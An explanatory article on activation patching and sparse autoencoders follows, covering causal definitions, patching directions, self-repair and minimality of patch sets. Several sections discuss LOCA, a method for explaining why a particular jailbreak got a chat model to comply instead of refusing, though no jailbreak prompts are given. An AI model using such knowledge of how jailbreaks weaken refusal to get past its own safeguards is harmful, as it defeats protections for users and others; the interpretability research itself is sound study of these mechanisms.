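# Minimal Causal Explanations of Model Behaviour from Sparse Activation Patching

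## What are activation patching and sparse autoencoders?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal computations of a neural network are responsible for one of its outputs. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. With language models, the goal is usually to explain why the model answered two related prompts differently. People can't interpret the copied numbers directly, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate and much simpler network, to rewrite them as a short list of components, many of which a person can name.

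*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" in a browser tool for people with no background in machine learning. A large language model continues the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris" because the landmarks are different. Nobody can tell from the text alone where in the model that difference is represented, or in what form, when the model computes the next word.

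### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", the last of them "um". The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and then revises that vector in a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The residual stream is the running vector at a token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at layer $l$ and position $i$ as

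$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $a$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and $m$ is the contribution of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the same space as $h$. Because each layer only adds to the stream, it makes sense to measure how much of an activation lies along a direction, using the component $h^\top v$, a single number.

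Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "um" can depend on "The" and on the earlier pieces of "Colosseum", but not on "is in the city of", which comes later. So a change to the activation at "um" can reach the final word "of", where the model makes its prediction, only through attention in later layers.

At the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. These probabilities cover only the next token, so to produce a longer reply the model appends a token and runs again.

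### Measuring how far an output has moved

To say that a change inside the model brought the output closer to "Paris", one needs a measure of closeness. The usual one for whole distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution $p$ and another distribution $q$ it is

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to continuations that are likely under $p$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two continuations exist. The model gives Paris 0.9 and Rome 0.1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and Paris 0.1 and Rome 0.9 on the Colosseum prompt. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or about 1.76. Now suppose an internal change moves the Colosseum prompt to Paris 0.45 and Rome 0.55. The divergence drops to 0.45, about three quarters of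 the way to zero, but Rome is still the more likely answer. At Paris 0.6 and Rome 0.4, the divergence is 0.23 and the answer has flipped. The divergence can therefore fall a long way without a flip, so an experiment needs a stated test for what counts as one. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ also changes the divergence, and would make the last figure 0.31.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) computes this divergence only on the first token of the reply, because generating and comparing whole replies after every internal change would take too much computation.

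A common alternative is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it most when measures disagree, because it ignores changes that raise both logits equally. They also point out that it can improve when a change merely breaks the model. Suppose a change made the model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In the invented example, the logit difference would rise from −2.2 to 0, which looks like progress towards Paris. The damage would show up in the KL divergence, which would rise to about 11.2. However, the KL divergence also registers shifts among tokens that have nothing to do with the question.

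### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching uses a target run, whose output the researcher wants to explain, and a reference run, which supplies the replacement values. With the Colosseum prompt as target and the Eiffel Tower prompt as reference, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the reference prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt without interference and record the output, "Rome".
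3. Choose a layer and a token position, for instance layer 20 and the token "um".
4. Run the target prompt again. When the computation reaches layer 20, overwrite the activation at "um" with the stored layer-20 activation at "Tower", and let everything after that run as usual.
5. Compare the new output with the old one.

Lincroft and colleagues report this experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Patching one vector at one position changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris", even though the prompt still contains the word "Colosseum".

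The effect of such a replacement has a simple formula. If $m$ is the measure of the output, then, in the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapted to this case,

$$\text{effect} = m\big(x_{\text{target}} \mid do(h = h_{\text{ref}})\big) - m(x_{\text{target}})$$

The $do$ marks an intervention: the experimenter sets $h$ to its value from the reference run, whatever the model would have computed there.

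The Rome-to-Paris result links the output to one site for one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues note that this does not mean the model holds the information only there, or that the same site matters for another pair. Researchers normally repeat the experiment across many layers and positions before they draw a wider conclusion.

The choice of reference prompt also determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda consider several reference prompts for a prompt about the Colosseum. An Italian translation would identify the activations that carry the language of the text, while a sentence about the Louvre would identify those that carry the landmark. Replacing "the city of" with "the country of" would identify those that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. The experiment cannot detect what the two prompts have in common, because copying a value over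 an equal value changes nothing.

### Steering and ablation

Several other interventions on activations look much like patching. They differ in where the new value comes from.

| Intervention | The activation $h$ becomes |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | $h_{\text{ref}}$, its value in the reference run |
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | its average over a dataset |
| Steering | $h + c\,v$, for a chosen direction $v$ and scale $c$ |

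Ablation removes information from an activation to test how the output changes. Setting the activation at "um" to zero would delete the information about the landmark, along with anything else the activation carries, perhaps that the text is English or that a place name has just ended. If "Rome" then disappears, any of these losses could be the reason, and the result gives no evidence about "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda add that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so replacing the activation with its mean is slightly more principled. They also note that ablation tends to push a model further from its ordinary internal states than patching does.

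In steering, the experimenter picks a direction and adds it, often at many or all token positions. There is no reference run, so the experimenter has to guess the scale. If the scale is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a reason for patching instead. In patching, the reference run sets the amount separately at each position.

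Researchers use the terms "patching" and "ablation" differently. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) classify copying values between runs as a type of ablation, which they call "interchange ablation". Heimersheim and Nanda treat zero and mean ablation as types of patching.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

The Rome-to-Paris patch replaces thousands of numbers at once, so it shows that something in the activation matters but not what. The obvious finer unit is the neuron, a single hidden unit of an MLP, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

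The leading explanation has been superposition. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly so. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, although the features interfere with each other somewhat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present. It stored more when the features were rare, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

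In 2026 several groups challenged this picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that the field had misread its classic examples of polysemantic neurons. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it, and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models. In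 the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

The argument is unsettled and mostly concerns the hidden units of MLPs. The residual stream is different because little in the architecture gives its individual coordinates a meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that for some representations, one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. Researchers who want interpretable directions in the residual stream therefore have to search for them.

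### What a sparse autoencoder does

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find such directions without deciding in advance what to look for. An SAE takes an activation $x$, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, in the early versions one that sets negative values to zero. Written out, the original activation is

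$$x = b_d + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

Each entry $i$ of the dictionary is a feature with a fixed decoder direction $v_i$ and an activation strength $f_i$ that varies from token to token. The reconstruction error is $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$.

A longer list would be no help if every entry were active, so training minimises two quantities together:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

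The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature strength, which drives most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $\lambda = 0.1$. The first two directions reconstruct the activation (3.1, 4.0) perfectly with strengths 3.1 and 4.0, for a loss of 0.71. The third direction alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), for a loss of 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Training would therefore favour the single feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fix the length of every direction at one, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

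Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail and trained others with up to 131,072. With a dictionary like this, a researcher can change one component's activation along one feature direction at one token position, instead of replacing the whole activation. In the search for minimal explanations, "patch" means a change of this kind.

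Marks and colleagues include the error term in their analyses as a separate component, and when they removed the residual-stream errors, the model performed much worse. So the model uses more than the readable part of an activation. Cirillo and colleagues also warn that a given dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher is looking for.

### Origins

Patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. In the standard example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their health. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "she" a probability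 of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaces "nurse", "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. To find how much of this shift passes through a particular neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes with "man". They found that much of the effect runs through relatively few components.

Meng and colleagues applied the idea to facts and called it causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, rather than using a second prompt. Once the noise stopped the model from answering "Seattle", they restored single activations to their values from the run without noise. On average over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points.

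Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published two of the first SAE studies on language models in autumn 2023. The Cunningham study already combined SAEs with activation patching. It used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the reference run had another name in place of "Bob". The researchers replaced feature strengths one after another and tracked the KL divergence from the reference output. They needed fewer replacements to reach a given divergence with SAE features than with principal components, the standard statistical way of choosing axes for a set of vectors.

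### Local and global explanations

The 8.7-point figure is an average over a thousand sentences, and Cunningham and colleagues ranked their features by average effect over fifty. Averages like these support a global explanation, which is meant to hold across prompts. A local explanation accounts for one output on one prompt, as the patch at "um" begins to do for "Rome". The 8.7-point average could arise if every fact depended moderately on that site, or if some depended on it heavily and others not at all. A true global explanation is more useful than a local one because it predicts what will happen on new prompts, but it can fail for the particular prompt that someone needs to understand.

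The main experiments with minimal patches concern refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, usually one that its developers trained it to treat as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request. Kumar and Ahuja note that most earlier work explains jailbreaks globally, for instance as prompts that weaken the model's internal representation of harmfulness. They suspect that different jailbreaks work through different concepts, so they ask why one particular jailbreak succeeded. Their method, LOCA, uses the successful jailbreak in place of the Colosseum prompt and the plainly worded request, which the model refused, in place of the Eiffel Tower prompt.

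## In what sense do patches that flip an output explain it?

When a few patches turn a successful jailbreak into a refused one, they explain why the model complied rather than refused. Philosophers call this a contrastive explanation. In the Colosseum example, the model wrote "Rome" rather than "Paris" because the activation at "um" had its Colosseum value rather than its Eiffel Tower value. Any successful set of patches supports an explanation of the same form: on this prompt, the model gave output $y$ rather than $y'$ because the components $S$ had the values $s$ rather than $s'$. Here $y$ and $s$ come from the target run, and $y'$ and $s'$ from the reference run.

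Changing the reference run therefore changes what a patch explains, even when the target prompt stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda consider several references for the Colosseum prompt, including an Italian translation and a sentence about the Louvre. Patching from these two identifies different activations. Both results are correct, but each explains the output "Rome" only relative to its own reference.

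LOCA, Kumar and Ahuja's method, uses the refused plain request as the reference, so the patches can identify what the rewording changed inside the model. They are much less suited to explaining why the model refuses requests on that topic, because both prompts share the topic.

### Changing the prompt instead

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a different use of counterfactuals. They explained an automated decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. If a bank's model turns down an applicant who earns £30,000, for example, the bank can tell the applicant that £45,000 would have been enough. This is useful to the applicant and doesn't require the bank to reveal how its model works.

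One can explain the output "Rome" by saying that the prompt mentions the Colosseum, and that a prompt about the Eiffel Tower would have led to "Paris". This explanation is true but leaves out everything that happens between the prompt and the answer. Similarly, the smallest rewording of a jailbreak that brings back the refusal would show which words matter, but not what the model computes from them.

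Patching keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model's intermediate activations. This may produce activations that no prompt would, a problem that changing the prompt avoids. LOCA combines the two approaches by comparing a pair of prompts, then using patches to narrow down which of the many internal differences between them are enough to reverse the output.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause

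The word "because" in a contrastive explanation needs a definition. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about one event, such as that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. Halpern calls the relation in claims about one event actual causality, and a local explanation needs this relation.

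Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the event would have happened but for the supposed cause. This test gives the wrong answer in a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so by the but-for test Suzy's throw was not a cause.

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition to deal with such cases, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It starts from a causal model, which consists of variables, an equation for each one, and a context that fixes whatever comes from outside. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how a language model fits this scheme. The prompt is the context, the activations and the output are the variables, and the layers supply the equations. Researchers who have the weights know every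 equation exactly and can rerun the model with any value changed, which is almost never possible in medicine or law.

In the modified definition, the values $X = x$ are an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold. Each has a counterpart in patching.

1. AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happen. In patching, the experimenter runs the target prompt without interference, records the activations and confirms the observed output.
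2. AC2: there are alternative values $x'$, and a (possibly empty) set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that setting $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents $\varphi$. In symbols, $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$, where $M$ is the causal model and $u$ the context. In patching, $x'$ is the set of reference values, and the experimenter checks that the output no longer occurs.
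3. AC3: no proper subset of $X$ also satisfies AC1 and AC2. In patching, the experimenter checks that no smaller selection from the set would do.

Suzy's throw counts as a cause because we can hold the facts in $W$ fixed. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. No fact we could hold fixed would make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hit the bottle whatever he did. In ordinary patching, $W$ is empty, because the experimenter changes the chosen components and lets everything after them respond.

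A set of patches that flips the output satisfies AC1 and AC2. Unnecessary members can be removed until no more can go, so every such set contains at least one actual cause. Showing that a particular set is itself a cause is harder, because AC3 requires ruling out smaller sets under all alternative values and all choices of $W$. An experimenter who tries smaller sets only with reference values, and with nothing held fixed, has checked a small part of that. For the same reason, a patch that fails to flip the output does not prove that the component played no part.

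The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern describes a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough. If the only variables are the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match together are a cause, but neither is a cause alone. If the modeller adds variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning only, the match only or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause on their own. For a language model, the variables might be whole activations, single neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and the same run can have different causes under each choice.

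Halpern says he knows of no way to prove a definition of causality right, and that one can only show it to be useful. Philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed other definitions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one by Sander Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary member of some set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) still uses the modified definition for neural networks because it handles cases like Suzy's and takes less computation than the earlier versions.

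### Two directions of patching

AC2 changes values in the target run. One can also patch in the opposite direction, and the results can differ. The restoring test is whether putting reference values into the target run suffices to bring back the contrasting output, such as the refusal. The reverse test is whether putting target values into the reference run suffices to produce the observed output there. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two procedures denoising and noising, and stress that they are not symmetric.

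They show this with a component $C$ that depends on two others, $A$ and $B$. Suppose $C$ decides whether the model refuses, and $A$ and $B$ are both on in the reference run and both off in the target run. If $C$ is an AND gate, the model refuses only when both are on, whereas if $C$ is an OR gate, either is enough.

| Components changed | AND gate, restoring test | AND gate, reverse test | OR gate, restoring test | OR gate, reverse test |
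|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone, or $B$ alone | no flip | flip | flip | no flip |
| both | flip | flip | flip | flip |

With the AND gate, switching on $A$ in the target run has no effect because $B$ is still off, but switching off $A$ in the reference run ends the refusal. With the OR gate, switching on $A$ in the target run restores the refusal, but switching it off in the reference run has no effect because $B$ is still on. An experimenter who changes one component at a time therefore finds both members of an OR gate with the restoring test and both members of an AND gate with the reverse test. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the same advice.

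Halpern's forest fire example has the same structure, but with AND and OR swapped, because the event to explain in the target run is compliance, which happens when the refusal gate is off. If refusal needs both components, either one being off is enough for compliance, just as lightning or a match was enough for the fire. Under the modified definition, the cause is then both being off together. If either component could have produced a refusal, compliance needed both to be off, and each being off is a cause by itself.

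"Sufficient" and "necessary" are easy to confuse here. Heimersheim and Nanda call the restoring test a test of sufficiency because the patched values suffice to restore the reference behaviour. The same result also means that the target run's original values were necessary for its output, given the rest of that run and this choice of replacement.

LOCA runs only the restoring test. Suppose refusal depends on an OR gate and the jailbreak has switched off both components. LOCA can restore refusal by patching $A$ alone, and then stop. Someone who concludes that the jailbreak worked by switching off $A$ would expect a prompt that switches off only $A$ to work too, but the other component would still trigger refusal. The reverse test would expose this mistake, because patching the target value of $A$ into the reference run would leave refusal intact.

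With an AND gate, LOCA has the opposite problem. It has to patch both components, so its explanation lists two changes as if the jailbreak had needed both, when either would have been enough. LOCA's result therefore shows what would have stopped this jailbreak, but not how much of the jailbreak's effect was needed for it to succeed.

Even components whose effects simply add up can look like logic gates when the experiment has a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a refusal score is positive when the model refuses, and patching $A$ and $B$ each adds 2 to it. If the target run scores −3, neither patch restores refusal alone, but both together raise the score to +1, as with an AND gate. If the target run scores −1, either patch is enough, as with an OR gate, even though $A$ and $B$ contribute the same amounts as before. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures for exploration because a pass-or-fail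 measure can attribute the whole effect to whichever contribution happens to cross the threshold.

The restoring test also tends to find a cross-section of the computation and miss the earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. When the target prompt is random words, restoring the neuron's value brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's reference value already reflects all the earlier computation, including the head's, so the success of restoring the neuron is not evidence that the head is unimportant.

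Running the search at several layers and linking the results into a chain can fail to fill the gap, for a reason Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking, but the boulder does not cause the hiker's survival. Dependence passes reliably along a chain when the first link can affect the last only through the middle one. The whole residual stream at a layer might be such a middle link, but there is no reason to expect a single readable feature to be one.

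Mueller also gives an example of the missing history. Marks and colleagues had traced how the small model Pythia 70M continues numbered lists. Their results included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no inputs to that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis to explain the feature's strength instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

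### Redundancy and self-repair

In the OR gate, changing either component alone in the reference run leaves the output the same, because the other is enough to produce it. Philosophers call this overdetermination when both causes act at once, as when two rocks hit the bottle together, and preemption when one cause acts and the other is only a backup, as Billy's rock was. A researcher who changes components one at a time will miss both components in a case of overdetermination. In preemption, Mueller notes, the researcher can still detect the active component, but can detect the backup only after disabling the active one.

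Language models behave in ways that resemble preemption. McGrath and colleagues describe the basic pattern with a toy model:

$$y = x + f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the input, and $x$ normally equals $u$, so $y = u$. If an experimenter sets $x$ to zero, $f$ takes over and $y$ is still $u$, so $x$ appears not to matter. Halpern's set $W$ gives the better answer because it lets us hold $f$ at its actual value of zero. Setting $x$ to zero then makes $y$ zero, so $x$ was the cause.

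*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* tested a 7-billion-parameter model similar to DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. The experiment replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer changed. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more, which the paper calls the hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had seen something similar in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the cause, but this model was trained without dropout.

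Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text like the models' training data. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the rest of the model makes up for when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

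Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a spare component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less and the correct answer's logit rises. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to this rescaling. A change can therefore have a weak effect even when the model has no second mechanism for the same behaviour.

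Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that correction between layers is common even when nobody intervenes. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. They did not test repair after patching, but their results are a reason to expect that the next layer will partly undo some patches.

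*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo et al., 2025) found in experiments on refusal that features inactive on a prompt could still matter after other features had changed. A list of the features active in the target run may therefore omit some that become important during the search.

It is unclear how often redundancy is strong enough to hide a cause completely. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if later components restore 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. But he argued that missing even a few causes matters, because the missing ones will not be a random sample if models store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. Since there are too many combinations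 of components to test them all, he recommended greedy searches over sets of components, and experiments that both remove a component where it is active and add it where it is not.

### Does a flip show more than control?

Cirillo and colleagues write that if a patch shifts the prediction, researchers consider the patched activation causally responsible for the behaviour. Critics object that a flip shows only that the patch can control the output. Pressing the brake stops a car whatever set it moving. Similarly, a feature might produce a refusal on any prompt whenever it is strong enough. Raising it would then defeat a jailbreak that had worked in a different way, and the supposed explanation would describe that feature rather than how the jailbreak worked.

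Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, put this objection in terms of Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with refusal as their example. On the lowest rung, a researcher asks whether certain activations correlate with refusal. On the middle rung, the researcher asks whether changing activations changes how often the model refuses. On the top rung, the researcher asks which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that jailbroke it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that patching typically identifies a "control handle", meaning something that can move the output, and that researchers often call it the mechanism. That word implies that no other change could have moved the output and that the model normally works this way, but flipping the output doesn't prove either claim.

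The habit seems to be widespread. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports, though they blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal conclusions. They chose the ten deliberately, but a second audit of 30 papers with two human coders supported the same conclusion. They object that authors treat a good score, such as a large effect from removing a component, as if it established what the component does.

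The best reply to the objection is that LOCA can set a component only to the value it had at the matching token of the refused prompt. If the component had the same value in both runs, the patch does nothing. A successful patch therefore shows that the two runs differed at that point, and that removing the difference would have flipped this run's output. In the car analogy, this is like discovering that the driver pressed the brake only on the trip where the car stopped. That explains why the two trips differed, though it doesn't explain anything about the engine.

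This reply succeeds for the narrow claim. LOCA's question is almost word for word the one Joshi and colleagues place on the top rung, and they accept that a positive answer supports a claim about that one forward pass. Their warning that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable concerns interventions that nobody has carried out, whereas LOCA carries out its intervention on the same prompt, in a network that anyone can rerun.

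A contrastive explanation can be true but shallow. If the patched feature sits in a late layer and does little more than signal an upcoming refusal, then "The model complied because its refusal feature was weak" nearly repeats the fact to be explained. Kumar and Ahuja report that in Gemma 3 the search needs fewer patches at later layers, so the shortest explanations may also be the least informative. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a combination of patches acts through a route the model never uses without patching.

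Joshi and colleagues ask for more evidence to support the stronger claim that the patched feature is part of how the model decides to refuse. They want experimenters to patch in both directions and to show that the feature has the same effect on other kinds of prompt, affects little besides the behaviour in question, and combines predictably with other changes. Lin and Liu ask authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. Kumar and Ahuja tested one assumption by trying other ways of matching the tokens of the two prompts, and found no significant difference in the results.

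## When is a set of patches minimal?

Kumar and Ahuja call LOCA's explanations minimal in their paper's title. Without some limit on size, a set of patches explains little. Patching enough components makes the target run nearly match the reference run, so the output flips simply because the two prompts differ. A small set that flips the output identifies which of the many differences between the runs were enough to flip it. But "minimal" has several meanings, and the strongest is much harder to establish than the weakest.

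### Four notions of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four notions of minimality for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and it is faithful if it still produces the network's behaviour when the experimenter replaces all the other components with fixed values. Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

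$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. Removing a node means setting it to 0. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its nodes equals $x_2$ for every input.

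- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one node whose removal makes it unfaithful. All six nodes together qualify, because removing $v_1$ changes the output, although removing $v_6$ does not.
- It is locally minimal if the removal of any single node makes it unfaithful. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ qualifies. It computes $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1 = x_2$, and taking away one node leaves either $x_1 \oplus x_2$ or 0.
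- It is subset-minimal if no proper subset is faithful. Here $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ fails, because $v_1$ alone is faithful. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ qualifies, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither node gives $x_2$ alone.
- It is smallest, or "cardinally minimal", if no faithful circuit has fewer nodes. Only $\{v_1\}$ qualifies.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes changes the output.

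The definitions also apply to patches, with two substitutions. "Faithful" becomes "flips the output", and removing a node becomes withdrawing a patch, which means leaving that component at its value from the target run. The last column of the table shows how many of the 64 subsets of the XOR network meet each definition.

| Notion | Requirement on a set of patches that flips the output | Circuits in the XOR network |
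|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a patch whose withdrawal undoes the flip | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Withdrawing any one patch undoes the flip | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Withdrawing any one or more patches undoes the flip | 5 |
| Smallest | No set with fewer patches flips the output | 1 |

Patching every candidate isn't guaranteed to flip the output, whereas a whole network is always a faithful circuit of itself. LOCA's two prompts usually differ in length, and the method matches their tokens by repeating or skipping some, so even a complete patch doesn't reproduce the reference run exactly.

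Other definitions of "minimal" in the circuit literature can allow circuits that are larger than necessary. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván analysed the criteria that Wang and colleagues used for a well-known circuit in GPT-2. They found circuits that count as faithful, complete and minimal even though smaller circuits meet the same three criteria.

### Adding the best patch first

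The obvious way to look for a small set is a greedy search, which applies the patch with the largest effect, then the patch that adds most to it, and so on until the output flips. Suppose there are three candidate patches, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and flipping the output takes a total effect of 10 on some measure of refusal.

| Patches applied | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a, b$ | $a, c$ | $b, c$ | $a, b, c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
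| Effect | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The greedy search takes $a$, adds $b$ or $c$ to reach 8, and then adds the remaining patch to reach 11. It returns three patches, although $b$ and $c$ are enough. Measuring the effects again after every step doesn't help, because $b$ and $c$ each add only 2 at first once $a$ is in place, and the search never removes a patch.

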